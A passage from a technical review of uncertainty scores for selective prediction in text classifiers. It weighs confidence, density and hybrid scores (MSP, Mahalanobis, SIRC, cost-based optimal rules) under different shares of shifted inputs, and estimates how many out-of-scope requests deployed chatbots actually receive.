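### Does measured shift explain the hybrid's gains?

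Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that the hybrid helps little on some datasets and suspected a large shift between training and test data. To measure the shift, they trained a logistic regression to tell training inputs from test inputs using their ELECTRA embeddings. A high F1 score means the classifier could separate the two sets.

Datasets with a high F1 tended to have small hybrid gains, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.8. The researchers conclude that when the shift is large, most mistakes fall on shifted inputs, which a density score already handles well, so a hybrid adds little.

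DDU, a density score that fits one Gaussian per class, did worse on its own than MSP on the three datasets with the highest F1. Its area was larger (worse) by 1% on ImplicitHate, 33% on Amazon and 52% on Jigsaw. This counts against the explanation, which predicts that density alone should do well on those datasets. The gains in that analysis come from a hybrid based on DDU. DDU alone clearly beat MSP on ParaDetox and 20 News Groups, where the classifier detected almost no shift.

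A simpler explanation fits the Amazon results better. Density adds little there, so the hybrid relies mostly on MSP and performs about as well as MSP alone. In one configuration, tuning gave the MSP rank 90% of the hybrid's weight on Amazon. The researchers offer a similar explanation elsewhere in the paper, attributing the poor density results on Amazon and Jigsaw to mistakes that come from ambiguity rather than shift.

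The shift measure itself is also doubtful, because F1 depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. Amazon has about 29,600 test reviews, and the researchers trained on a sample of about 20,700. If the logistic regression used these two sets and F1 refers to the test class, guessing "test" for every review gives a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

2 · 0.59 · 1 / (0.59 + 1) = 0.74.

The reported value is 0.75. For Jigsaw and ImplicitHate, the same guess would give 0.67 if the training and test samples were equally large. The reported values are 0.69 and 0.66.

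At the other end of the scale, ToxiGen has ten times as many training inputs as test inputs, and SST-5 has almost eight times as many. A classifier that always guesses "training" would be right about 90% of the time on both, but its F1 would be zero. The reported values are also zero, so the classifier could have missed a real shift. The measure may therefore reflect dataset sizes more than shift.

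Memorization could also be mistaken for a shift, because the embeddings come from a model that had already learned the training examples, in some cases over more than ten passes through the data. Fine-tuning tends to pull each training example toward others of its class, whether or not the example is typical. The model wasn't trained on the test examples, so a logistic regression could distinguish them from the training examples even if both came from the same distribution.

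Even a detectable shift does not necessarily cause mistakes. For example, the 2014 news sentences in the translation experiment were easy to distinguish from the held-out data but also easy to translate.

### How distance can find errors without any shift

On ParaDetox, the density score outperformed the other scores by a wide margin even though there was no sign of shift. This is partly because it measures distance to the nearest class mean. If the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, an ambiguous input between two clusters is far from both.

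Suppose one-dimensional embeddings come from two equally common classes, each with variance 1. If the class means are at −3 and +3, an ambiguous input at 0 has a squared distance of 9 from the nearest mean, larger than that of 99.9% of training inputs, so the distance alone is enough to detect it. If the means are at −0.5 and +0.5, the same input has a squared distance of only 0.25, which is unremarkable. An input at +3 is rated much more uncertain, with a squared distance of 6.25, even though the classifier assigns it to the upper class with 95% probability.

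The two clear cases are consistent with this. ELECTRA reached a validation accuracy of 97% on ParaDetox, which suggests well-separated classes. On Amazon it reached 74%, and the five star ratings overlap in the embeddings. The model can be likely to misclassify a review that falls between four and five stars even though the review lies in the middle of the training data. But accuracy doesn't reliably predict which score will do better. With BERT, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on SST-5 even though the validation accuracy was only 53%.

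RDE, the variant with a separate covariance for each class, shows the same contrast more strongly. Its area was 9.0 on ParaDetox, even better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but 5,759 on Amazon, 63% worse than MSP. If RDE does capture the boundary between classes, it doesn't do so when they overlap as much as Amazon's.

The choice of metric probably also enlarges the ParaDetox result. AURC penalizes confident errors heavily, and the classifier makes few errors on ParaDetox. With MSP, the most confident 70% of predictions contained about eight mistakes. If the test set has about 4,000 comments and roughly 3% are misclassified, those eight mistakes account for more than half of MSP's AURC. A density score could achieve a much lower AURC just by ranking a handful of errors as less confident. The gap in AUROC might be much smaller.

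### Sentence difficulty in several languages

Khallaf and Sharoff tested in-domain and shifted inputs separately, so their comparison covers only π = 0 and π = 1. Their classifier, a multilingual version of BERT trained on five languages, labels sentences as simple or complex. The shifted tests include the encyclopedia text and simplified Spanish news.

The distance-based scores did rather well in domain. The table gives error-detection AUROC for three languages. Isolation forest, an older method for finding outliers, counts the random splits of the embedding space needed to isolate an input.

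| Score | Arabic | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Under the usual rule, confidence should have scored best on this test. But the results vary a lot between the five cross-validation folds, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12, so the differences on English mean little.

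The advantage also disappears at the rejection rates that Khallaf and Sharoff consider realistic. Rejecting the 5% most uncertain Russian sentences raised macro F1 by 1.7 percentage points with MSP, 1.6 with the Mahalanobis distance and 1.3 with the isolation forest.

Rejecting uncertain sentences helped less on the shifted tests with every method. The distance-based scores became especially unstable, and using them sometimes lowered macro F1. Confidence scores with test-time dropout degraded less.

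This is the opposite of "density wins under shift", but it fits the earlier formulas, in which detecting shift doesn't help once every input is shifted. Density scores should do best on test sets that mix the two sources, because those include the pairs on which density has its best chance. The study did not test such a mixture, so it gives no evidence about how density scores perform there.

### Medical texts

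*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compares MSP with four density scores, six hybrids and several dropout methods on medical records and mental-health texts. Some of the same researchers worked on the earlier eight-dataset study. For most tasks, the paper uses a PRR over the remaining outputs, up to 50% rejection. For assigning medical codes, where one record can have several correct labels, it uses a similar ratio based on F1.

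| Task | MSP | Mahalanobis | Best density score | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Diagnoses from outpatient visits | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Depression, essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Depression, social media | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
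| Anxiety, descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Anxiety, COVID texts | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The last two columns make density scores and hybrids look better than they are, because they show the best of four and the best of six methods, chosen after seeing the results. On the five mental-health datasets, standard deviations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, which is too large to draw conclusions from any of them except the depression essays. On those essays, MSP and RDE both work, while the Mahalanobis distance barely beats random rejection.

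On the essays, one density score reaches 0.55 and another 0.10, although both use embeddings from the same kind of model. Two density scores can differ much more from each other than the better one differs from confidence, so testing a single density score provides little evidence about density scores in general.

The outpatient data come from the records of a large European city and are the closest to a real deployment. Density scores did poorly on their own, with RDE reaching 0.17 and the Mahalanobis distance providing nothing useful. The hybrid of MSP and RDE reached 0.47, clearly above MSP's 0.40, but the hybrid of MSP and the Mahalanobis distance only matched MSP. A weak density score can still help if it catches a few mistakes that MSP misses, as input distance did in translation.

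Hybrids did not always help. On the anxiety descriptions, MSP ranked mistakes worse than chance, and every hybrid did worse than the Mahalanobis distance alone. The samples are too noisy for the exact numbers to be reliable, but a hybrid can clearly perform worse when one of the scores it combines is misleading.

One result in the hospital task looks like a mistake. The value is −0.27 for entropy and 0.38 for MSP, but with two classes they should be equal, as they are on the mental-health datasets. The most likely cause is that the entropy ranking was reversed.

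Vazhentsev and colleagues report one value per dataset and don't separate familiar from unfamiliar patients. The shares of shifted inputs and in-domain errors in these tests are unknown. A hospital could not tell from these numbers whether a density score would help with patients from another region.

### What counts as in-domain for a general-purpose model?

All the models in these comparisons had one task and a definite training set for it, but the shift share can still be hard to state. In the translation experiment, only the held-out set of the ten test sets is strictly in-domain, so π = 0.9. With the same test sets and translations, π falls to 0.6 if the three other WMT news sets also count as in-domain. The law set shares more of its vocabulary with the training data than the held-out set does, and counting it as in-domain too lowers π to 0.5.

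The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model, which has learned from news, forums, legal texts and much else. A density score measures distance from a reference set, and the obvious choice, all the training data, makes the score nearly meaningless. If the in-domain and background Gaussians used for the relative distance both describe a broad sample of the web, they are identical, and every input gets a score of 0.

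A developer can instead fit the density score to examples of one task, such as BBC articles for a summarization service. A large distance then means that an input is unlike those examples, but the model may have seen plenty of text like it in training. The score would flag a court ruling, for example, even though a general-purpose model might summarize it just as well as a news story.

If a model's error rate is the same on shifted and in-domain inputs, the shifted share of errors (ω) equals the shifted share of correct answers (κ). A perfect shift detector's AUROC for detecting errors is then (1 + ω − κ)/2 = 0.5 under every mixture, no better than chance. The more evenly a model performs across domains, the less it helps to know an input's domain. When error rates are equal, a density score can help only by tracking difficulty within a domain, as output distance did for the dialogue summaries.

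The medical comparison covers only encoder models, which classify text but don't generate it, and leaves large language models to future work. So its results, and those of the other classification studies here, may not apply to a general-purpose model that writes its answers.

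## Can one hybrid score win under every mixture?

In general, no single hybrid score ranks mistakes best for every share of shifted inputs, because the best possible ranking changes with that share. Still, hybrid scores were more dependable than confidence or density alone in several of the comparisons on text.

### The ideal score contains the shift share

Suppose a system knew exactly how likely the model is to be wrong on each input. Declining the inputs with the highest probability of error would give the lowest expected risk at every coverage. For an input x that could come from either source, that probability is

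P(error | x) = P(in | x) · r_in(x) + P(shifted | x) · r_out(x),

where r_in(x) is the probability of an error if x is an in-domain input and r_out(x) is the probability if it is a shifted one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is shifted:

P(shifted | x) = π·g(x) / (π·g(x) + 1 − π).

The density ratio g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is the number of times more common x is among shifted inputs than among in-domain ones.

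The next table compares two invented inputs, with r_out = 0.8 for both.

| Input | r_in | g | Error probability at π = 0.05 | Error probability at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear but unusual | 0.1 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| B, ambiguous but typical | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The system should decline B first when less than 14% of inputs are shifted, and A first when more than 14% are. A hybrid with fixed weights gives A and B scores that don't change with the mixture, so it ranks them in the wrong order on one side of 14%. If the system can decline only one of the two, the wrong choice adds 0.16 expected errors when 5% of inputs are shifted and 0.22 when half are.

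Only some pairs of inputs cause this conflict. If r_out is the same for all inputs and higher than r_in, the order of two inputs can depend on π only when one has the higher r_in and the other has the higher g. A fixed hybrid can therefore come close to the ideal ranking if ambiguous inputs also tend to be unusual.

The conflict also disappears if r_out(x) = r_in(x) for every input, because the error probability is then r_in(x) at any mixture. A confidence score that gave the true error probability on both sources would be the best score under every mixture, without a density term. Kamath and colleagues' question-answering model fell far short of this because it was overconfident on shifted questions. Density helps to the extent that it corrects such differences between confidence and the true error probability.

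### Optimal rules with costs

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the optimal rule for a system that should decline every shifted input, whether or not the model would get it right. They assign a cost c_in to declining an in-domain input, a cost c_out to accepting a shifted one, and the remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out, to accepting an in-domain mistake. The system should decline x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r_in(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

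The rule uses confidence alone at one extreme, c_out = 0, and the density ratio alone at the other, c_in + c_out = 1, where accepted in-domain mistakes carry no penalty.

Changing the costs can reverse a decision, just as changing the mixture can. With c_in = 0.25 and c_out = 0.3, the left side is 1.55 for input A and 0.24 for input B, so the system declines A and answers B. Lowering c_out to 0.01 changes the values to 0.12 and 0.30, so the system answers A and declines B.

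The shift share does not appear in this formula, but it enters when an operator limits the total fraction of inputs that the system may decline. Let c be the relative cost of accepting a shifted input, 1 − c the cost of accepting an in-domain mistake, and λ the price of using up one unit of the budget. Working through the constrained problem gives c_in = λ(1 − π) and c_out = c − λπ, up to a common scale (the paper's appendix has the two labels the other way round). If every accepted error costs the same, then c = π, and the rule simplifies to

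P(error | x) > λ, with r_out = 1.

This is the ideal score again, with the shift share inside it.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, set a different constraint. Their system must accept at least a fraction q of in-domain inputs but may decline any number of shifted ones. It minimizes

(1 − c) · (error rate among accepted in-domain inputs) + c · (fraction of shifted inputs accepted).

They proved that the best score is a weighted sum:

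s(x) = r_in(x) + [c·q / (1 − c)] · g(x).

Neither the objective nor the score contains π. Franc and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, especially because the share of shifted inputs often changes over time.

The advantage holds for an operator who can state c directly. But both terms of the objective are rates within a source, so c has to express how much each source matters. For an operator who wants the fewest accepted errors in total, the correct weight on g is π / (1 − π). With c = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the formula of Franc and colleagues gives a weight of 0.9, which is right for that operator only if 47% of inputs are shifted. If the true share is 5%, the weight should be 0.05. Input B should then come first, but the weight of 0.9 puts A first, at 4.6 against 0.58. This operator's choice of c therefore has to depend on π, even though π does not appear in the score formula. A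 cost-based version in the paper's appendix also contains the factor π / (1 − π).

The constraint affects the ranking even when both kinds of error are weighted equally. If shifted inputs always count as errors, A should overtake B at a shift share of 6% under a target for in-domain acceptance, but at 10% under a limit on total rejections. These shares differ because rejecting a shifted input counts toward the rejection limit but not against the acceptance target. An operator with a fixed number of human reviewers may therefore need a different hybrid from one who promises service to 90% of legitimate users, even if their traffic is the same.

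In both theories, an accepted shifted input is a mistake by definition. In question answering or translation, the model gets many shifted inputs right, so a developer would also have to estimate r_out(x), which requires labelled shifted inputs.

### Estimating the rule from data

A plug-in estimator replaces each unknown quantity in the optimal rule with an estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues describe one that uses labelled in-domain data and the unlabelled "wild" sample mentioned earlier. In the description below, w is the shifted share of that sample.

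1. Train the classifier on the labelled data and take r_in(x) = 1 − max_y p(y | x).
2. Train a second output of the network to tell the labelled data from the wild sample. Its odds estimate the ratio ρ(x) = p_wild(x) / p_in(x).
3. Average ρ over inputs that are certain to be in-domain. Shifted inputs never look like these, so the average estimates 1 − w.
4. Solve for the density ratio: g(x) = (ρ(x) − (1 − w)) / w.
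5. Put r_in, g and the costs into the rule, then search for the rejection price that meets the budget.

For example, if 10% of the wild sample is shifted, an input with g = 5 has ρ = 0.9 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4. If the network estimates 1.3 instead, step 4 returns a g of 4. Dividing by w = 0.1 multiplies any error in ρ by ten, so the estimate of g is most sensitive to errors in ρ when shifted inputs are rare.

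Franc and colleagues changed the second step. Because the wild sample also contains in-domain inputs, even a typical input might have come from it. If the two samples are equally large and half the wild sample is shifted, the probability that such an input came from the labelled set is at most 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. An ordinary logistic regression can output values up to 1, so they added a constant to its denominator to limit the output to the correct maximum. On ImageNet, the weighted sum had a lower area with the corrected model on all five shifted datasets, for instance 6.4 instead of 7.3 on SSB-Hard, a set of classes that resemble those in ImageNet.

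The other version of Narasimhan and colleagues' method needs no wild sample. It takes an existing shift-detection score and treats it as the ratio p_in / p_out. This is risky because the scale of a score matters in a sum, as well as its order. A detector can order every input correctly and still produce a bad hybrid because its values are not ratios.

Adding the raw Mahalanobis distance, or its rank, to a confidence score differs from adding the density ratio g. If the in-domain embeddings follow one Gaussian and shifted inputs spread evenly over the embedding space, g is proportional to exp(D/2), where D is the squared distance. Increasing D from 10 to 20 multiplies g by 148.

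### Why in-domain data alone cannot settle the weights

Many hybrids use only in-domain data. Franc and colleagues proved that no such method can have a general guarantee, and their result depends on what they require of the method.

The goal is a learning algorithm that, given enough in-domain examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best selective classifier with high probability. The number of examples needed may depend on the desired precision but not on the data, and the guarantee must hold for every in-domain distribution, every shifted distribution and every share of shifted inputs. The algorithm must also have at least two different selectors to choose from, since otherwise there is nothing to learn.

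The conflict arises because the optimal selector depends on g, which depends on the shifted distribution, and in-domain examples contain no information about that distribution. For example, suppose half of all in-domain inputs are short and half are long, both with an error probability of 0.1, and the system must accept at least half of the in-domain inputs. If all shifted inputs are short, the best selector declines every short input and so accepts no shifted ones. If all shifted inputs are long, the best selector declines every long input instead.

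The training data is identical in both worlds, and adding more in-domain examples would not change that, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing differently. If it accepts a fraction a of short inputs and b of long ones, the constraint requires a + b ≥ 1. It accepts a fraction a of shifted inputs in the first world and b in the second, so in at least one world it accepts at least half of the shifted inputs, while the best selector accepts none.

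In a more general formal proof, Franc and colleagues show that an algorithm with the guarantee would also solve a related shift-detection problem. Fang and colleagues had earlier shown that problem to be unlearnable from in-domain data.

Narasimhan and colleagues give a similar counterexample for confidence. One of ten classes is missing from the training data, and the nine known classes are equally likely for every input. MSP is then 1/9 everywhere, so it cannot identify the inputs that probably belong to the missing class, however common they are.

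The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible shift, but a method can still do well on a particular one. It can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming something about the shift or by collecting data on it. Density scores rely on assumptions. The plain Mahalanobis distance works like a density ratio if shifted inputs spread evenly over the embedding space. The relative distance from the summarization experiment in effect assumes that shifted inputs resemble general web text. These assumptions may be reasonable, but in-domain validation data cannot confirm them.

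### SIRC protects the in-domain ranking

SIRC, the hybrid of Xia and Bouganis, gives up optimality for safety. It starts with a confidence score and adds shift information in a way that hardly disturbs the order of ordinary inputs. With MSP as the confidence score, its uncertainty is

U_SIRC(x) = (1 − MSP(x)) · (1 + exp(−b·(S(x) − a))).

S is a second score that is lower for shifted inputs, such as the negative of the embedding part of ViM. Using only in-domain data, the developer sets a to three standard deviations below the mean of S and b to one divided by that standard deviation.

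The table shows how the multiplier grows as S falls. The last column gives the minimum MSP an input needs to be accepted if the system declines everything with U_SIRC above 0.5.

| S, relative to its in-domain mean | Multiplier | MSP needed |
|---|---|---|
| at the mean | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 below | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 below | 21.1 | 0.98 |

On a plot with MSP on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis, the boundary between answering and declining is a sigmoid. For typical inputs it is almost a vertical line, so the system decides by confidence alone. At lower values of S, it bends toward an MSP of 1, so only very confident predictions pass. A weighted sum of MSP and S has a straight, sloping boundary, so S affects ordinary inputs as much as unusual ones. Xia and Bouganis argue that this makes right and wrong in-domain predictions harder to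 separate when S does not help distinguish them.

The protection works well in their experiments. The entropy version's low crossovers, calculated earlier, imply that it lost only about a quarter of a percentage point of AUROC to MSP on in-domain errors.

The same design limits what SIRC can catch. It multiplies the model's own estimate of its error probability, so an input with an MSP of 0.99995 still scores only 0.001 when S is six standard deviations below the mean. The ideal score works the other way round. If every shifted input counts as an error, it can be written as

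1 − P(error | x) = (1 − r_in(x)) / (1 + g(x)·π/(1 − π)),

so unfamiliarity reduces the probability of being right, and no amount of confidence can make up for a very high density ratio.

SIRC also has little effect on near shifts. An input whose S is close to the in-domain mean gets a multiplier of about 1.05 even if it comes from another domain, so its hybrid score depends mostly on confidence.

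SIRC also doesn't adapt to the mixture, since a and b stay the same whatever the share of shifted inputs. If input B from the earlier example has a typical S, SIRC ranks A above it only when A's S is more than 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. That threshold may be too strict for a system with many shifted inputs and too lenient for one with almost none.

### Does the optimal form win in practice?

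Franc and colleagues compared SIRC with their weighted sum, using the same r_in and g for both. They took r_in from an ImageNet classifier and learned g from examples of the shifted data. The table gives the area under the curve of their risk against in-domain acceptance, in percent, with c = 0.5 (lower is better). They also tuned each hybrid on the test set, which no real system could do, to find the best result each form could achieve.

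| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Density ratio alone | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| SIRC, usual settings | 13.2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Weighted sum, weight from the formula | 6.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| SIRC, tuned on the test set | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Weighted sum, tuned on the test set | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

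Both hybrids beat both single scores on every dataset. The sum with its formula weight clearly beats SIRC at its default settings, but much of that gap comes from the settings. After tuning, SIRC is close to the sum on every dataset except textures, and is marginally better on NINCO, a hand-cleaned set of hard examples. SIRC's defaults suit a score that varies smoothly around its in-domain mean, and a density ratio may not behave that way.

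The large gains also depend on data that few developers have. Franc and colleagues trained the ratio estimator on up to half of each shifted dataset and tested on the rest, so it had learned from the same shift it had to detect. Training on an unlabelled mixture worked almost as well, but half of that mixture was shifted data from the same dataset. When they replaced the learned ratio with existing shift detectors, the results were much closer to those of MSP. On SSB-Hard, the best weighted sum of this kind scored 17.4 and the best SIRC 17.0, compared with 17.5 for MSP alone.

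A poor estimate of the ratio harms the optimal rule more than it harms SIRC. Narasimhan and colleagues tested SIRC and a plug-in version of the optimal rule on a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, without any shifted training data and with the embedding part of ViM as the shift score. SIRC had a lower area than MSP on 11 of 12 shifted datasets and a slightly higher one on the twelfth (0.219 against 0.217). The plug-in rule was better than MSP on seven and worse on five. It sometimes improved on MSP by more than SIRC did. On food photographs, for example, the area was 0.164 for the plug-in rule, 0.174 for SIRC and 0.181 for MSP. But on ImageNet-O the plug-in rule had an area of 0.285, far worse than SIRC or MSP. When the shift score was instead the size of the embedding vector, the plug-in rule was worse than MSP on all 12 datasets.

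Narasimhan and colleagues also varied the mixture, in a CIFAR-100 experiment with 25%, 50% and 75% shifted test images. On each of the five shifted datasets, at every share, the lowest area came from one of their three plug-in estimators. This is encouraging, but the best estimator differed between datasets, and on textures it changed between 25% and 50%. Their threefold penalty for accepting shifted images makes even the 25% share equivalent to an equal mixture in expected loss, so the experiment gives no evidence about traffic in which shifted inputs are rare.

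For a developer with only in-domain data, SIRC is therefore the safer choice, because a bad shift signal does little harm to its performance. The weighted sum becomes attractive once the developer has a sample of the actual shift to learn the ratio from.

### Tuning on data without any shift

Most hybrid scores for text have a weight that the developer tunes. If the tuning data is held out from the training set, it contains no shifted inputs, so the tuned weight is the best one for a mixture without them.

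Suppose the score r_in + β·g is tuned on a set of in-domain inputs like A and B. B is more likely to be wrong, so the best weights rank B first, and any β below 0.0625 does this. The tuning set gives no basis for choosing among these values or for choosing a larger one. But if half of the deployed system's inputs are shifted and the operator wants to accept a fixed share of the in-domain inputs with as few errors as possible, β should be 1.

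Such tuning can still give a density score a large weight if the score happens to detect in-domain errors, as it did on ParaDetox. The weight then reflects how useful the score is for detecting those errors, which may be quite different from how useful it is under shift.

The remedy is to tune the hybrid's weight on a mixture the developer chooses deliberately. This requires a pool of labelled shifted inputs as well as the in-domain pool. The shifted inputs should preferably come from other sources than the final test, so that the hybrid's weight does not fit one particular shift. The same two pools can be reused for every mixture by counting each in-domain input with weight (1 − π)/n_in and each shifted input with weight π/n_out, where π is the target share of shifted inputs and n_in and n_out are the pool sizes. With 900 in-domain inputs, 300 shifted inputs and π = 0.1, a shifted input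 counts one third as much as an in-domain one.

Repeating the calculation for several values of π shows how much the weight depends on π. If the weight changes a lot, the system should store the confidence and density scores separately rather than only their sum. Neither score depends on π, so an operator with a new estimate of π can recombine them without retraining the model.

### Ranks that depend on the rest of the test set

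Rank-based hybrid scores, such as HUQ and the rank sum, depend on the set of inputs used to compute the ranks. If a researcher uses the test set, an input's hybrid score depends on which other inputs are in it.

Suppose a hybrid averages each input's percentile ranks for confidence and density, and the test set contains only in-domain inputs. The researcher then adds an equal number of shifted inputs, which have the same spread of confidence but are all farther from the training data than any in-domain input. The original inputs keep their confidence ranks, but their density ranks halve.

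| Input | Confidence rank | Density rank before | Hybrid before | Density rank after | Hybrid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.525 |

X was more uncertain than Y before the addition and is less uncertain after it, although the model, the weights and both inputs are unchanged. In this example, the in-domain inputs share only the lowest 1 − π of the density ranks, so density influences their order less as the shift share grows. That might help by protecting the in-domain ranking, but nobody chose the size of the effect. A sweep over mixtures with such a hybrid would compare a slightly different score at each point. In deployment, inputs arrive one at a time, so there is no complete test set to rank them against.

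Computing the ranks against a fixed in-domain reference set avoids this. The reference set should exclude the model's training inputs, because memorization can make every new input look unusual by comparison. As a simple check, an input should get the same score alone as it does in a large batch.

With a fixed reference set, every input farther out than the most distant reference input gets the same top rank, so the hybrid score doesn't separate mild shifts from extreme ones beyond that point. Where that distinction matters, a developer can instead measure distance in units of the in-domain standard deviation, as SIRC does. This also keeps each score independent of the other test inputs.

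## What mixtures do deployed systems meet?

To weight a hybrid score for real traffic, an operator needs an estimate of π, but most shift shares in the literature were chosen by benchmark designers. Counts from a few live systems range from under 20% to over 70%, partly because researchers counted different things.

Much of the evidence concerns task assistants, which are chatbots that match each request to one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or tracking an order. Requests that match no intent are out of scope. For a classifier that can only choose from the list, they are shifted inputs with e_out = 1.

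### One dataset, many shift shares

CLINC150 is a widely used test of whether assistants recognize out-of-scope requests. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues paid crowd workers to write it (*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, 2019). The test set has 30 requests for each of 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, so π is 18%. Some of the out-of-scope requests were workers' mistakes, and others came from prompts based on topics from Quora and Wikipedia. They were hard to collect, because only about 69% of the requests written for out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The 18% reflects how many the researchers gathered and isn't based on user traffic.

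Later researchers changed the share of out-of-scope requests for their own experiments. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope requests but notes that an earlier study used the same test set without them. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed intents covering about a quarter of the in-scope examples and treated those examples as out of scope too. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope texts into the test set and treats only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known. The counts below for that paper are approximate and assume that test requests for the remaining intents count as unknown.

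| Use of CLINC150 | In-scope test requests | Out-of-scope test requests | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests discarded | 4,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Original test set | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Qian and colleagues, all domains | 3,390 | 2,110 | 38% |
| 75% of intents known | 3,375 | 2,325 | 41% |
| Qian and colleagues, banking only | 400 | 1,450 | 78% |
| 25% of intents known | 1,125 | 4,575 | 80% |

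The half-and-half split in the test sets of Kamath and colleagues and of Narasimhan and colleagues is also a choice, as is the 75% in the summarization experiment. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, treat some topics as known and the rest as unknown, so the share of inputs on unknown topics depends on how many topics they hold out. Narasimhan and colleagues do mention in a footnote that companies may be able to estimate the real proportion from their logs.

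### Counts from live systems

In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) counted out-of-scope requests to three live chatbots, for a mattress shop, a fitness supplement shop and a gaming service. They labelled the first messages that users sent over 15 days. The error rates in the table are for a BERT classifier they trained on in-scope examples. The last column applies the error share formula.

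| Chatbot | Messages | Out of scope | π | e_in | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 397 | 166 | 42% | 27% | 73% |
| Supplements | 991 | 539 | 54% | 16% | 88% |
| Gaming | 983 | 708 | 72% | 42% | 86% |

If these shares are typical, half-and-half benchmarks are not extreme for narrow chatbots. But the counts cover only first messages, and Arora and colleagues marked anything in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope, even if the chatbot supported the request. Annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels, but many disagreements were about which of two overlapping intents applied, so they probably agreed more often about scope.

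A second deployed assistant seems to have had far fewer out-of-scope requests. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,492 real utterances for *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. When a fine-tuned language model checked every utterance, the system found 70% of the out-of-scope ones, and 51% of the utterances it flagged were out of scope. For every 100 out-of-scope utterances, it therefore flagged 70 correctly and about 68 in-scope ones by mistake. It gave 86% of in-scope utterances the right intent, so those 68 mistakes are at most 14% of in-scope utterances. That means there were at least 470 in-scope utterances for every 100 out-of-scope ones, so π is at most 18%. This assumes that all the figures come from the same utterances, and those may not be a random sample of the traffic.

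Out-of-domain requests caused at most 4% of the recorded failures of Amazon's assistant for its own employees. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,915 things that employees wanted from the assistant and found that it failed on 427. Their scheme has seven causes of failure. The five most common explain 410 of the failures, which leaves at most 17 for misrouted and out-of-domain requests combined.

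That 4% could be far too low an estimate of ω. Another 164 failures were retrieval failures, and some of these may have come from questions that the company's documents didn't answer. If all did, the share could be as high as 42%. Language models assigned most of the labels, and the researchers deliberately oversampled long conversations.

Where documents define the scope, the boundary can also depend on a similarity threshold. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) analyses 4,093 queries to a student support system. Staff resolved 2,664 of them without linking to an existing answer, but between 173 and 355 of those did match existing content, depending on the threshold.

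Operators often have the data to estimate the mix, even if outsiders don't. The British Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots of a chatbot that answers from official guidance. Users asked about 26,000 questions and made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, about one for every 50 questions. The account reports that the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions, but not what share of all questions was out of scope. According to the official transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a language model sorts incoming questions into categories, and the system stores questions for 12 months. The system rejects questions containing personal data, such as phone numbers, before storing them, so the log leaves out some traffic.

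For a general-purpose model, a breakdown of queries by topic doesn't give the share that are shifted, because what counts as shifted depends on the density score's reference set. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose WhatsApp chatbot, 17% of sampled queries concerned culture and general knowledge. A few people can also have a large effect on the mixture. In the same study, regular users were 8% of all users but sent 83% of the queries that people typed themselves.

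### Near shift may be the common case

Qian and colleagues worked on a platform that over 10,000 customers used to build chatbots. They report that out-of-scope requests to business assistants often come from the same domain as the in-scope ones and are harder to detect than requests from other domains. In one of their examples, a shop's assistant can handle "Can I buy a cell phone?" but not a question about the latest model of a particular phone.

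Accounts of other systems fit this description. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes engineers who, unsure of a chatbot's abilities, asked it to check whether a network address was reachable, which it couldn't do. *Marcel* (2025), a chatbot for university applicants, declined to answer some questions because of gaps in its knowledge base or the university's website. Far shift also occurs. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a help desk for scientists who submit protein structures. The system has a filter for sales pitches, job applications and spam, but it also receives scientific questions that its documents don't cover.

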